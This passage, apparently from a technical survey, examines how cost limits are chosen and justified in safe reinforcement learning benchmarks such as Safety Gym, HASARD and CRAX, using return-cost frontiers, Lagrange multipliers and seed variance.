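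Later researchers have used the same number for other tasks. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, used 25 on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. In one of them, a hopping robot must stay below a speed limit, which is very different from steering around obstacles. They give no reason for 25 either, or for the limit of 5 in their own small test, which is 10 percent of the 50-step episode.

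### What an average of 25 permits

An average of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps in every episode. It also allows 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine, or one episode in forty that is unsafe from the first step to the last. Since cost is never negative, the limit does put a ceiling on how common very bad episodes can be, by a result known as Markov's inequality. If C is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, then

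$$\Pr(C\ge k)\le \frac{25}{k}.$$

If a policy averages no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode, at most one episode in ten can have 250 or more. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 25 on the probability of at least one unsafe step, which is no restriction because a probability can't exceed 1. A policy can therefore do something unsafe in every episode and still meet the limit. On the warehouse route, an unsafe rate of 2.5 percent over 50 decisions would be 1.25 unsafe steps per trip, or 125 times what the owner allows.

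The count also includes every kind of unsafe step equally. Safety Gym penalizes the robot for entering a marked circle on the floor, touching a vase, pressing the wrong button, and bumping into a pillar or a moving object. The software reports a separate cost for each kind, so a designer could allow 25 steps in the circles and no collisions with moving objects. Ray and colleagues instead use a single constraint in which any unsafe step costs 1. They say in the same report that robots working with people should never injure them, so the limit of 25 can't mean 25 acceptable injuries. It makes more sense as a limit on near misses, but then a designer needs to know how often a near miss leads to harm.

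Eckel and colleagues also object to the total because it ignores whether unsafe steps come in a row. In their 50-step test, the agent has to get as near as it can to the centre of a circle without entering the forbidden area around it. They show two paths with similar total cost. One has 8 unsafe steps in a row, while the other has at most 3 because the agent keeps touching the edge and backing out. They argue that a long violation does more harm than a few short ones and teaches the agent less about where the boundary is.

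An alternative is to measure the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, as a fraction of the episode's length. The highest value in each batch is then averaged over the batches from one third of training, though the reported results average only the worst tenth of those batches. On the hardest version of the test, CPO and WCSAC had the same overall rate of unsafe steps during training, 0.11. In the middle third of training, CPO's longest runs took up 31 percent of an episode and WCSAC's took up 57 percent. In the last third, the figures were 20 and 50 percent.

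This measure can also miss a high total cost. On three of the four versions, another method, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, took the shortest path straight through the forbidden area. It had the lowest scores in the later stages of training, although its average cost was about 9 against a limit of 5. WCSAC had long unsafe runs in training but ended with an average cost of 0.01 on the hardest version, well within the limit. Eckel and colleagues accept that the measure has to be read together with the total cost. Whether a long run is worse also depends on the harm. If a vase breaks at the first touch, ten separate touches could break ten vases, while one long contact breaks only one.

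Their results for finished policies give the average cost over all test episodes and over the worst half of them, from which the average of the better half follows:

| Policy, with a limit of 25 | All episodes | Worst half | Better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with a multiplier, hopping robot | 15.1 | 15.2 | 15.0 |
| CPO, circling robot | 13.2 | 24.5 | 2.0 |
| CPO, robot reaching goals | 42.6 | 85.2 | 0 |

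The hopping robot and the circling robot both meet the cost limit with similar averages. The hopping robot breaks its speed limit about equally often in every episode, while nearly all of the circling robot's unsafe steps occur in half of its episodes. The goal-reaching robot exceeds the cost limit, with no unsafe steps in half of its episodes and an average of 85 in the other half. These figures are rough because they come from only ten test episodes for each of three training runs.

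A limit on an episode's total cost allows a larger share of unsafe steps when the episode ends early. With a limit of 25, a robot can be unsafe for 2.5 percent of a full 1,000-step episode, but for a quarter of an episode that ends after 100 steps. The hopping robot's episodes can end early, and early in training TRPO with a multiplier had a lower total cost than another method partly because its episodes were much shorter. Its longest unsafe runs took up a larger share of each episode than the other method's.

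### Aiming for zero

If the unsafe event is a serious accident, the natural limit is zero. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues take this view in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022). They think a limit on total cost per episode suits things like energy use, but that avoiding accidents requires a constraint at every step. Their toolkit, SafeRL-Kit, compares algorithms by whether the trained policy has no unsafe steps.

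They don't set d to zero in training, however. With a limit close to zero on the episode total, they say, the agent often either stops improving or ends up above the limit anyway. An episode can contain thousands of steps, so the limit is easy to break, and the algorithm can't easily identify which actions caused the violation. A separate limit on the immediate cost of each action doesn't work well either, because an action can be harmless now and make a crash unavoidable later, as when a car gets too close to a wall to brake in time.

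Their solution is to limit the discounted cost that the agent can expect from now on, at every state it visits:

$$Q_c(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}c_{t+k}\Big]\le\delta .$$

Here δ is a cost limit, not the violation probability it stood for earlier. Zhang and colleagues use δ = 0.1 on all six of their tasks, which range from a running robot with a speed limit to a car in traffic. They justify the value by how far ahead it makes the agent plan. An unsafe step that is certain to happen k steps from now adds $\gamma^k$ to the sum. With γ = 0.99, this exceeds 0.1 for anything up to about 229 steps ahead, so the agent has to act now to avoid it. They describe their setting as a planning span of at least 100 steps and add that a longer span than necessary does no harm. For example, if a racing car can avoid an obstacle with 20 steps' notice, looking further ahead doesn't change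 what it should do. They also report that the methods were robust to the value of δ.

Of the reasons given for a cost limit in these papers, this one has the closest connection to the physical task, because a designer can measure how long a car takes to stop. But it only covers accidents that are certain. If an action has a 10 percent chance of an unsafe step immediately and no risk afterwards, its expected cost is 0.1 and the limit allows it. The warehouse robot could take all 50 of its shortcuts under this rule, since even at the start of the route the expected number of collisions ahead is only 0.05. Their own proposition shows how small the limit would have to be to control the risk of each step. To keep it at or below ε for the next T steps, they require

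$$\delta\le\varepsilon\,\gamma^{T}.$$

For a 1 percent risk over 100 steps with γ = 0.99, δ has to be about 0.0037, which is 27 times smaller than the value they use.

### Limits tuned to make the task hard

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built *HASARD*, a benchmark of six first-person tasks on the engine of the video game Doom, including collecting items on platforms above lava and climbing down into a cave. They chose the default cost limits by experiment so that each task would be a substantial challenge but leave some margin for error. This is sensible for a benchmark, since a limit that every algorithm meets easily can't separate good algorithms from bad ones, but the limits don't reflect how much harm would be acceptable. The margin doesn't reflect unavoidable harm either, because the tasks are designed so that an agent can always avoid all cost.

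The algorithms that hold their cost at the limit settled near 50 on three of the tasks and near 5 on the other three, which suggests limits of about 50 and 5. The unit of cost differs from task to task. In the cave, for example, a fall from a greater height adds more cost. This partly addresses the complaint about severity, but a total of 50 could still come from one terrible fall or many small ones.

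Tomilin and colleagues point out that real-world safety requirements vary. A self-driving car can't be perfectly safe among unpredictable pedestrians, while errors in a nuclear reactor are unacceptable. They let users change the limit for problems like driving, and for problems like the reactor they supply versions of the tasks in which any violation has immediate consequences. They also ran one algorithm with one limit above the default and one below it. Stricter limits gave lower rewards, sometimes out of proportion to the change. Spoor and colleagues trace how return varies with the limit on each of their tasks.

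A designer might instead set the limit as a fixed fraction of the unconstrained agent's cost. The HASARD limits don't follow this rule. On level 1, the limit of 5 in a task where the agent must collect health items and avoid poison is about a tenth of the unconstrained agent's cost, while the limit of 50 in a task where the agent carries weapons is nearly half. A fixed fraction would adapt to each task, but it would allow more harm in tasks where the unconstrained agent causes more. In the lava task, the unconstrained agent's cost doubles from 173 on level 1 to 348 on level 3, so a limit of 29 percent would rise from 50 to about 100.

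### A uniform limit against limits set task by task

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, scale the limit to the difficulty of the task and call this a standard protocol. On Safety-Gymnasium they allow 5 unsafe steps for each of three robots running under a speed limit, 20 for Goal (reach a target location while avoiding static obstacles), 35 for Push (push a box to the target location) and 40 for Button (press the right button among obstacles, some of which move). They argue that using one limit for every task is uninformative, because a loose limit makes easy tasks trivial and a tight one makes hard tasks infeasible.

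They tested this by training again with a limit of 20 on every task. The results for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which had access to the true cost, were as follows:

| Task | Task's own limit | Return at own limit | Return at a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
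| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

Li and colleagues say that returns on Push and Button fell to near zero for all the methods they compared, which made the methods indistinguishable. "Near zero" overstates the drop for this algorithm, which kept 38 percent of its return on Push and 29 percent on Button. Its return still fell steeply, by a larger percentage than the limits, which dropped by 43 and 50 percent. The methods could also still be told apart by their costs, since one exceeded the limit on both tasks, with 28 unsafe steps on Push and 26 on Button. Another had a negative return on Button.

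The limit of 20 was also feasible. The algorithm in the table met it on both tasks, with average costs of 19.8 and 18.5, but earned less. A better algorithm might earn more at the same limit, though this is an open question. Tomilin and colleagues found evidence for this in the hardest version of the task with poison to avoid. An agent trained directly on that version earned 6.7, while one that spent the same total training time working up through the easier versions earned 18.8, and both kept their cost below 5. The lower return under a strict limit may therefore be partly due to what the algorithm failed to learn, rather than to the limit itself.

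For the running robots, raising the limit from 5 to 20 quadrupled the permitted number of unsafe steps but raised the return by at most 7 percent. Their costs at the higher limit were between 19.5 and 20.8, so the limit was still restricting them. The lower limit looks like the better choice for these tasks, however much harm one considers acceptable.

For Push and Button, the argument supports a higher limit only for comparing algorithms. It allows twice as many unsafe steps in Button, where some obstacles move, as in Goal, because Button is harder to do well. A bystander near the robot would have no reason to accept the extra unsafe steps. Another option is a different single limit. Li and colleagues tried only 20 and didn't test whether a uniform 40 would make Goal too easy.

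The limits and the reasons for them vary widely across these papers:

| Work | Tasks | Limit | Reason stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, 2019 | 18 Safety Gym tasks | 25 unsafe steps per episode | none stated |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | six robot and driving tasks | 0.1 expected discounted cost from every state | plans at least 100 steps ahead |
| Eckel and colleagues, 2024 | circle test, 50 steps | 5 unsafe steps per episode | none stated |
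| Eckel and colleagues, 2024 | three Safety-Gymnasium tasks | 25 unsafe steps per episode | none stated |
| Tomilin and colleagues, 2025 | six Doom tasks | about 50 on three, about 5 on three | a challenge with some margin for error |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | three running robots | 5 unsafe steps per episode | scaled to difficulty |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Goal, Push, Button | 20, 35 and 40 unsafe steps per episode | scaled to difficulty |
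| Li and colleagues, 2026 | two highway driving tasks | 0.1 | none stated |

The disagreement is easiest to see in the speed-limit tasks, where Eckel and colleagues allow a hopping robot 25 steps above its speed limit and Li and colleagues allow their running robots 5. None of the stated reasons refers to an acceptable amount of harm.

### Learning the limit from people's judgements

Li and colleagues mainly aim to avoid having to specify a cost limit. People compare pairs of recorded runs, say which is safer, and label each run as safe or unsafe. A neural network then learns a cost for each run, scaled so that the boundary between safe and unsafe is zero, and the agent trains with zero as its limit.

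The usual way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 depends on the difference between their costs:

$$\Pr(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,C_1-C_2}}.$$

The standard model ranks runs well but can misjudge how bad the worst ones are, and the average cost depends on how bad they are. True costs tend to have a long tail because a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to remain unsafe for a while. On Goal, an agent trained with the standard model averaged a learned cost of 0.12, close to the limit of zero, but a true cost of 27 unsafe steps, above the true limit of 20. Li and colleagues add a margin that raises the learned cost of unsafe runs further, and their agent averaged 18.5 unsafe steps. They also tried the simpler remedy of training the standard model towards a stricter limit of 18, 15 or 10, which reduced the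 true cost but gave a worse balance of reward and safety than their method. That remedy also requires knowing the true limit, which the method is supposed to learn.

In the robot experiments, a program with access to the true costs answered the questions instead of people, and it marked a run as safe if its cost was within the task's limit. The limits the researchers chose, 20, 35 and 40, therefore entered through the labels. When 30 percent of the simulated preference labels on Goal were wrong, the learned distribution of costs was slightly further from the truth than the standard model's. With real people, the limit would depend on what they were willing to call safe. They would also judge one run at a time, whereas the agent has to meet the limit only on average, so a policy could satisfy the learned constraint while producing some runs that all of them would have marked unsafe.

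## How learned behaviour changes with the cost limit

Whether a cost limit comes from custom, tuning or people's judgements, a designer can still ask what a different limit would change. Take the warehouse robot whose 50 shortcuts save different amounts of time, from 5 minutes for the best down to 0.1 for the worst, each at a risk of 0.001 collisions. Its owner can work out the answer for any limit:

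| Cost limit (expected collisions per route) | Shortcuts taken | Minutes saved | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 81.0 | 35.5 |
| 0.03 | 30 | 106.5 | 25.5 |
| 0.04 | 40 | 122.0 | 15.5 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 127.5 | 5.5 |

### The frontier and its slope

The curve through these points is the return-cost frontier, R(d), which gives the highest return achievable at each expected cost d. For any policy below the curve, another policy achieves a higher return at the same expected cost.

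The slope of the frontier is the return gained per unit of extra permitted cost. At d = 0.01, the robot takes ten shortcuts. An eleventh would save 4.0 minutes and add 0.001 expected collisions, so the slope just above the limit is 4,000 minutes per collision. The tenth saved 4.1 minutes, so the slope just below the limit is 4,100. When the robot trained under this limit, the Lagrange multiplier λ settled between these two slopes.

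The match holds in general. Suppose a policy maximises $J_R-\lambda J_C$ and has an expected cost of exactly d. Any other policy with a cost of at most d must then earn no more, so this policy is on the frontier and its return is R(d). Now take the best policy π′ for some other limit d′. It can't beat the first policy on the penalised score, so

$$R(d')-\lambda J_C(\pi')\le R(d)-\lambda d.$$

Since π′ has a cost of at most d′, it follows that

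$$R(d')\le R(d)+\lambda\,(d'-d).$$

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ. It touches the frontier at d and never falls below it anywhere else. Where the frontier is smooth, such a line has to be the tangent, so λ is the slope:

$$\lambda=\frac{dR}{dd}.$$

The frontier has a corner at every whole number of shortcuts, where λ can take any value between the slopes on the two sides. If the best unconstrained policy already meets the limit, the frontier is flat there and λ is zero.

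The frontier can't become steeper as the limit rises. An agent could choose randomly between two policies at the start of each episode. Depending on the odds, its average return and cost could lie anywhere on the straight line between theirs, so the frontier never falls below such a line. In the original warehouse, where all the shortcuts are alike, the whole frontier is a straight line with a slope of 1,000. When λ is 1,000, every point on that line is equally good, which is why λ hovered around that value.

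### Frontiers measured on eight tasks

Researchers train many policies to estimate the frontier for a neural network that steers a simulated robot, because nobody can calculate it. In the March 2026 version of their study, Spoor and colleagues did this for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks: Goal, Button, Push, Circle (in which the robot drives in circles), and four tasks in which robots run under a speed limit.

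The study trained PPO with 25 fixed penalty weights, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, running each weight with ten random seeds for 35 million steps. Return and cost were averaged over the last 5 percent of each run. The study also tested three ways of meeting a stated limit, at two limits per task, for a total of 2,480 runs and about 57,000 core-hours.

The curves of return against cost have three main shapes. On the circling task, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. On the button task, it is close to a straight line, so each extra unit of cost adds about the same amount of return. For the hopping robot, it is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

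The hopping robot's curve flattens and then steepens again, so it can't be the true frontier. A robot that chose at random, with suitable probabilities, between a policy from the start of the flat stretch and one from the far end of the curve would do better than the measured policies in between. Either training fell short of the best policy for some weights or the averaging distorted the curve. Return on this task also falls briefly as the permitted cost rises, and Spoor and colleagues suspect that averaging is the cause, since their curves smooth over runs that differ widely.

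Spoor and colleagues also say that the speed tasks are more restrictive than the others because their frontiers are steeper, although they attribute the difference to the scales of return and cost. This doesn't follow from the slopes alone, because multiplying every reward by ten makes the slope ten times steeper without changing what the robot should do. Comparing tasks would require a common unit, such as the percentage of return lost. Spoor and colleagues do caution that a steep stretch isn't necessarily harder to learn.

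Their results for gradient ascent, the simple update rule for λ, show the practical effect of changing the limit. The last column gives the change in return divided by the change in the limit.

| Task | Limits | Return at lower limit | Return at higher limit | Return gained per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10 and 25 | 6.6 | 22.8 | 1.08 |
| Button | 10 and 25 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 0.34 |
| Push | 10 and 25 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 0.25 |
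| Circle | 10 and 25 | 42.4 | 41.8 | −0.04 |
| Hopper | 25 and 400 | 1,683 | 1,683 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | 25 and 400 | 3,128 | 3,400 | 0.73 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 and 400 | 2,746 | 2,940 | 0.52 |
| Ant | 25 and 400 | 3,387 | 2,727 | −1.76 |

Raising the cost limit from 10 to 25 more than triples the return on Goal but leaves it near 42 on Circle. A designer could therefore justify choosing 25 on Goal because the robot achieves little at 10, but that argument doesn't hold on Circle.

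On the Circle task, too, most of the steep rise in reward must occur at very low costs. With a fixed weight, the circling robot earned a reward of 43.4 at an average cost of 3.9, only 6 percent less than the 46.1 that the best method earned under a cost limit of 25.

On Ant, return fell by about a fifth when the cost limit rose from 25 to 400. Every policy that meets the lower limit also meets the higher one, so the best achievable return can't have fallen, and the drop was a failure of training.

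The fixed weights tell a similar story about slopes. The weight at which the averaged cost curve crosses a limit of 25 was 0.73 on Push and 4.33 on Button. Tightening the limit to 10 raised these weights to 2.24 and 7.95, in line with a frontier that gets steeper towards zero cost. But the weights aren't slopes in the raw units of return and cost, because the training procedure first puts the two gradients on the same scale. Up to an overall factor, each update follows

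$$\nabla J_R-\lambda\beta\,\nabla J_C,\qquad \beta=\frac{|\nabla J_R|}{|\nabla J_C|}.$$

A weight of 1 gives return and cost equal influence on every task, and the actual exchange rate between them is λβ. On the Goal task, the weight for a limit of 25 is 2.31, while raising the limit from 10 to 25 adds an average of about 1 unit of return per extra unsafe step.

### The limit requested and the cost obtained

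Spoor and colleagues compared gradient ascent with two other ways of meeting a limit. One keeps λ fixed at a value chosen from the sweep for that limit. The other is a PID rule, a standard control engineering method that can set λ from the current excess of cost over the limit, the accumulated excess, and how fast the cost is rising, though they used only the first two terms.

On Goal, the PID rule exceeded both of the cost limits it was given. With a limit of 10, it earned a return of 22.3, more than three times as much as gradient ascent, at a cost of 27.5. With a limit of 25, it earned 24.7 at a cost of 30.8. The robot behaved nearly the same way under both limits, so a frontier needs achieved cost on its horizontal axis. Plotting return against the requested limit would wrongly suggest that the frontier is almost flat between 10 and 25.

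The settings may explain the overshoot. In the formulas Spoor and colleagues give, one unit of excess cost adds 0.035 to λ at each update under gradient ascent, but only 0.0001 to the accumulated term of the PID rule. The PID rule could therefore raise λ too slowly on a task that needs a large value. They tested only one PID configuration and say a broader search would give a better picture of the method.

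As in Ray and colleagues' ranking, a method that exceeds the cost limit can't be ranked best. Gradient ascent was best in seven of the sixteen combinations of task and limit, the PID rule in six and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining combination, Goal with a limit of 25, no method met the limit, although two exceeded it by about half an unsafe step.

The ranking of the two rules also changes with the limit. On the four navigation tasks, gradient ascent won on three at a limit of 10, but at a limit of 25 the PID rule won on all three tasks that had a winner. Only Walker2d had the same winner at both of its limits. A researcher who tests at a single limit could therefore report either rule as better, depending on the limit chosen.

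Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at several limits, with at least one on a steep part of its frontier and one on a flatter part:

| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Goal | 15 and 40 |
| Button | 50 and 150 |
| Push | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | 5 and 400 |

None of these lists includes the customary cost limit of 25. The recommendation is meant for comparing algorithms, and it suits that purpose because a method that does well only under a loose limit would do poorly under the other one. A limit of 400 lets a running robot exceed its speed limit for 40 percent of a 1,000-step episode, which is reasonable as a test condition but would be a strange safety requirement.

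The curves also depend on the algorithm. In a smaller trial on Circle, with 15 weights and five seeds, Spoor and colleagues replaced PPO with SAC, which learns from stored past experience. The frontier had a different shape, and PPO offered the better trade-off. Their reported Pareto frontier is therefore the best that one algorithm reached, and the true frontier may lie above it.

### Sweeps on other tasks

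In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a faster set of simulated safety tasks, such as a humanoid that has to move under a low ceiling and a six-legged robot that has to walk without using some of its feet. They trained PPO with a Lagrange multiplier at cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it. This is consistent with a frontier that flattens as cost rises, as were the results from HASARD's stricter and looser limits.

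A cost limit can also have no effect. On two of the eight CRAX tasks at the easiest level, the humanoid under the ceiling and a two-legged robot on a path with hazards, even ordinary PPO finished below a cost of 25. Raising the limit from 25 to 35 can't raise the best achievable return on those tasks, so any difference between runs at the two limits comes from training.

*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of cost limits. Four simulated robot hands play a passage from Mussorgsky's *Pictures at an Exhibition*, and the cost measures how far their total power use exceeds a reference level at each of the 720 time steps. The algorithms CPO and CUP trained for 5 million steps at each of four limits (4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144), with three seeds.

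CPO followed the pattern expected from the frontier, with lower return and less accurate playing at the two strict limits than at the two loose ones. Loosening the limit didn't consistently help CUP, which played least accurately at the loosest limit. As with the Ant, a looser limit can't lower the best achievable performance, so CUP's result reflects how it trains. Both algorithms' costs ended above the strictest limit, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that it is hard to satisfy in 5 million steps. A longer run might satisfy it.

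Even with the same instrument and reward, how much performance an agent loses can depend on the kind of harm being limited as well as on the limit itself. Across six piano tasks, CPO and a related method could keep the finger joints within a safer range without losing return or accuracy compared with ordinary PPO. Under limits on power use, the safe algorithms reduced cost but also played worse.

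In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to join a busy highway. The cost covers collisions, situations that a short-range prediction flags as risky, and pointless manoeuvres such as steering right after the car has already merged. They tried limits of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 on the expected discounted cost. Large limits made training unstable and raised the average cost, while small ones slowed training. The average reward changed only slightly across the four limits. Cost was lowest and reward highest at 0.01.

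They conclude that a designer can tune the limit for safety without affecting the reward. That may be true of their system, but two of its features would weaken the trade-off between reward and safety. The reward already includes a safety term, so a policy trained without the cost signal would still learn to avoid collisions to some extent. A separate module also predicts the result of each action and replaces unsafe actions before the car carries them out. When a filter like this removes most of the danger, changing the cost limit has little effect. In medium traffic, adding the module cut the constrained method's average cost from 0.13 to 0.02.

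The result is also hard to reconcile with how the same researchers propose to set the limit. They use hand-written rules to convert the user's appetite for risk and the traffic density into a limit between 0 and 0.1. For a risk level of 45 percent and a traffic density of 0.57, the rules give 0.0595. But if 0.01 yields both lower cost and higher reward than 0.05 or 0.1, as the sweep indicates, even a passenger who accepts more risk has no reason to want the higher limit. A preference about risk matters only when there is a trade-off between cost and reward, and the sweep of four limits didn't show one.

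### Sweeping a weight instead of a limit

A sweep of penalty weights can trace the same frontier as a sweep of limits, but a designer can predict less about a policy's behaviour from a weight than from a limit. Spoor and colleagues chose fixed weights for a limit of 25 by sweeping weights on the same tasks used to test them, and the results were uneven. On the circling task, the average cost was 4.8, which they attribute mainly to the smoothing of their curves. For the hopping robot, the cost was 6.3 and the return was 23 percent below that of gradient ascent. For the Ant, the cost was 0.5 and the average return was −2,602, compared with 3,387 for gradient ascent.

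In the *CRAX* comparison, Tomilin and colleagues count a method as safe on a task if its cost ends below 25. PPOCost, which subtracts the cost from the reward and has no cost limit, was safe on 88 percent of the tasks at the easiest level, 38 percent at the next and 25 percent at the hardest, where the hazards are denser or the rules stricter. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier was safe on 88, 100 and 100 percent, but it achieved lower returns as a result and was the best safe method on only 2 of the 24 combinations of task and level.

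A weight is still useful because two policies trained with the same weight trade return for cost at the same rate, as long as the training hasn't rescaled the gradients. A designer who knows how many minutes of delay are as bad as one collision could set the weight from that figure and let the frontier determine how much harm results. The warehouse owner started with a limit of 0.01 and didn't have that figure.

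### Reading a limit off the curve

To use a frontier, the designer trains policies at several limits or weights, plots each policy's return against its achieved cost, and draws the upper edge. The owner then finds the highest acceptable cost on the horizontal axis and reads off the return. The slope at that point is the return gained or lost per unit of cost. In the warehouse, an owner with a limit of 0.01 learns that the robot will save 45.5 minutes, and that cutting the limit to 0.009 would reduce the saving by 4.1 minutes.

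The knee of a frontier, the point where a steep curve turns flat, may not be an acceptable limit. Below the knee, avoiding a unit of harm gives up a lot of return, and above it, allowing another unit adds little. Suppose 20 of the warehouse shortcuts save 5 minutes each and the other 30 save 0.1 minutes each. The frontier then climbs steeply until the knee at 0.02 expected collisions, which is twice the owner's limit, and is almost flat after that.

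The knee of the frontier, beyond which more collisions save little extra time, depends on the warehouse and not on how harmful the collisions are. The frontier plots only collisions against minutes saved, so the knee would be in the same place if the robot were hitting cardboard boxes instead of people. If the building had 40 good shortcuts instead of 20, the knee would move to 0.04, even though people would be no more willing to be hit.

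The curve can, however, show that a limit is needlessly loose. Under gradient ascent, lowering the limit from 400 to 25 did not reduce the hopping robot's return, and it reduced Walker2d's by only 8 percent and HalfCheetah's by 7 percent. Keeping a limit of 400 would therefore need a good reason. But a limit at the knee of the curve may still allow far too much harm, as the warehouse example shows.

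The vertical axis also needs checking, because return may not measure what the owner wants. In a piano test without a safety limit, Xu and colleagues added noise to what the hands could sense. The return barely changed, but the accuracy score, which combines the share of pressed keys that are correct with the share of required keys that are pressed, fell from about 0.29 to 0.15. A frontier that plots return could look flat even where the playing gets much worse.

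Training settings can shift the whole trade-off curve between return and cost. On the box-pushing task in *CRAX*, lowering PPO's clip setting, which caps how far one update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the return of three safe methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. A designer who had measured the curve at 0.3 might have loosened the cost limit to get more return, when better training could have achieved it within the original limit.

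Measuring a frontier also takes many training runs. Tomilin and colleagues report that, at its peak, their simulator runs 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium, and that their full evaluation took two weeks on one GPU instead of close to a year. Some methods avoid repeated runs by training one policy for many limits.

### How variation between runs blurs the curve

Two runs with the same limit but different seeds can produce quite different policies, so each point on a measured frontier has a spread around it. To see how many runs a reliable point needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on each of the eight easiest *CRAX* tasks. They measured uncertainty as the half-width of the 95 percent confidence interval (a range that should contain the true average 95 times in 100) divided by the average. This was about 90 percent with two seeds, 40 percent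 with three and 22 percent with five.

The hardest tasks stayed near 30 percent even with 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally learned nothing useful. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A sweep with three seeds per limit, like the piano study, can therefore rank neighbouring limits in the wrong order, and CUP's drop in accuracy at the loosest limit may be partly due to chance.

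Using ten seeds per point helps but still leaves some slopes unclear. The rough ranges below are calculated from the standard deviations that Spoor and colleagues report for gradient ascent. On Goal, raising the limit from 10 to 25 increased return by between about 14 and 19 units, so return clearly rises steeply with the limit there. On Circle, the effect of the same change could be anywhere from a loss of about 8 units to a gain of about 7. Return may well be flat there, but these runs can't rule out a gain of 15 percent or so.

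A designer also deploys one trained policy, which may exceed the limit even when the average over ten runs meets it. Under a cost limit of 25 on Circle, gradient ascent produced an average cost of 19.9, with a standard deviation of 7.7 between runs. If costs are roughly normally distributed across runs, about a quarter of runs exceed the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need, to make a given run more likely to comply.

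The return lost to such a margin depends on how much the cost varies between runs and how steeply return changes with cost. To keep 95 percent of the Circle runs below 25, the average cost would have to fall to about 12, if the spread stayed the same. That would sacrifice almost no return, because the robot's return was 42 even at an average cost of 9.6. On Goal the costs varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.56, so a margin of one or two unsafe steps would be enough. But each step of margin would reduce the return by about one unit, or 5 percent.

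## Adjusting the numbers during training or choosing them afterwards

People use the word "adaptive" for three different methods. The first changes the limit used in training, as when a designer trains a robot with a limit of 20 unsafe steps so that the finished robot stays below 25. The second keeps the limit fixed and raises the Lagrange multiplier λ when cost is too high. The third trains an agent for many limits so that a user can pick one at deployment.

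The PID rule, which Spoor and colleagues compared with gradient ascent, shows where the limit enters:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\xi_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\big),\qquad \xi_k=J_C(\pi_k)-d.$$

The three terms are the current excess, the accumulated excess and the latest rise in cost, each with its own step size K. The rule uses the limit d only as a constant to subtract from the measured cost.

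### Training to a stricter limit

The simplest way to move the limit is to train below the one that matters. The margin worked out earlier for Circle allowed for the spread between training runs, but an algorithm may also overshoot its limit by b on average. If the spread has a standard deviation of s and is again roughly normal, about 95 percent of runs will meet the limit d when the training limit is

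$$d_{\text{train}}=d-b-1.64\,s.$$

On the Button task, with d = 25, gradient ascent overshot by 1.7 with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the training limit should be about 19.5. With only ten runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.6 and 4.2, which puts the training limit between 16 and 21. The formula also assumes that the overshoot stays the same when the limit changes, but with a limit of 10, gradient ascent undershot by 2.2.

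Spoor and colleagues trained with cost limits of 10 and 25 to compare update rules, but their runs can also be used to test a large margin if 25 is treated as the actual limit. For the PID rule, the table shows how many runs would meet that limit, estimated from the reported averages and standard deviations.

| Task | Runs that meet 25 after training at 25 | Runs that meet 25 after training at 10 | Return after training at 25 | Return after training at 10 |
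|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 60% | nearly all | 46.1 | 41.3 |
| Goal | under 1% | 12% | 24.7 | 22.3 |
| Button | 51% | 99% | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Push | 92% | nearly all | 5.5 | 2.0 |

On Button, the margin raised the chance of compliance from about half to nearly certain and reduced the return by 29 percent. On Push, where most runs already complied, the same margin reduced the return by 64 percent and improved compliance very little. On Goal it hardly helped, because the robot behaved nearly the same way under both limits. A designer therefore can't rely on a standard margin such as "10 percent below the limit" and has to set the margin using trial runs with the same algorithm on the same task.

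### Raising the limit during training

A robot may stay within its cost limit once trained but do a lot of damage while learning. To reduce this damage, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, start with a strict limit and gradually loosen it, a procedure they call Simmer. They had noticed that stricter limits usually led to smaller spikes in cost during training, and suggest that an agent under a strict limit quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe.

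Their agent also sees how much of its budget is left. This "safety state" z starts at the current limit, and each step's cost c reduces it:

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=(z_t-c_t)/\gamma .$$

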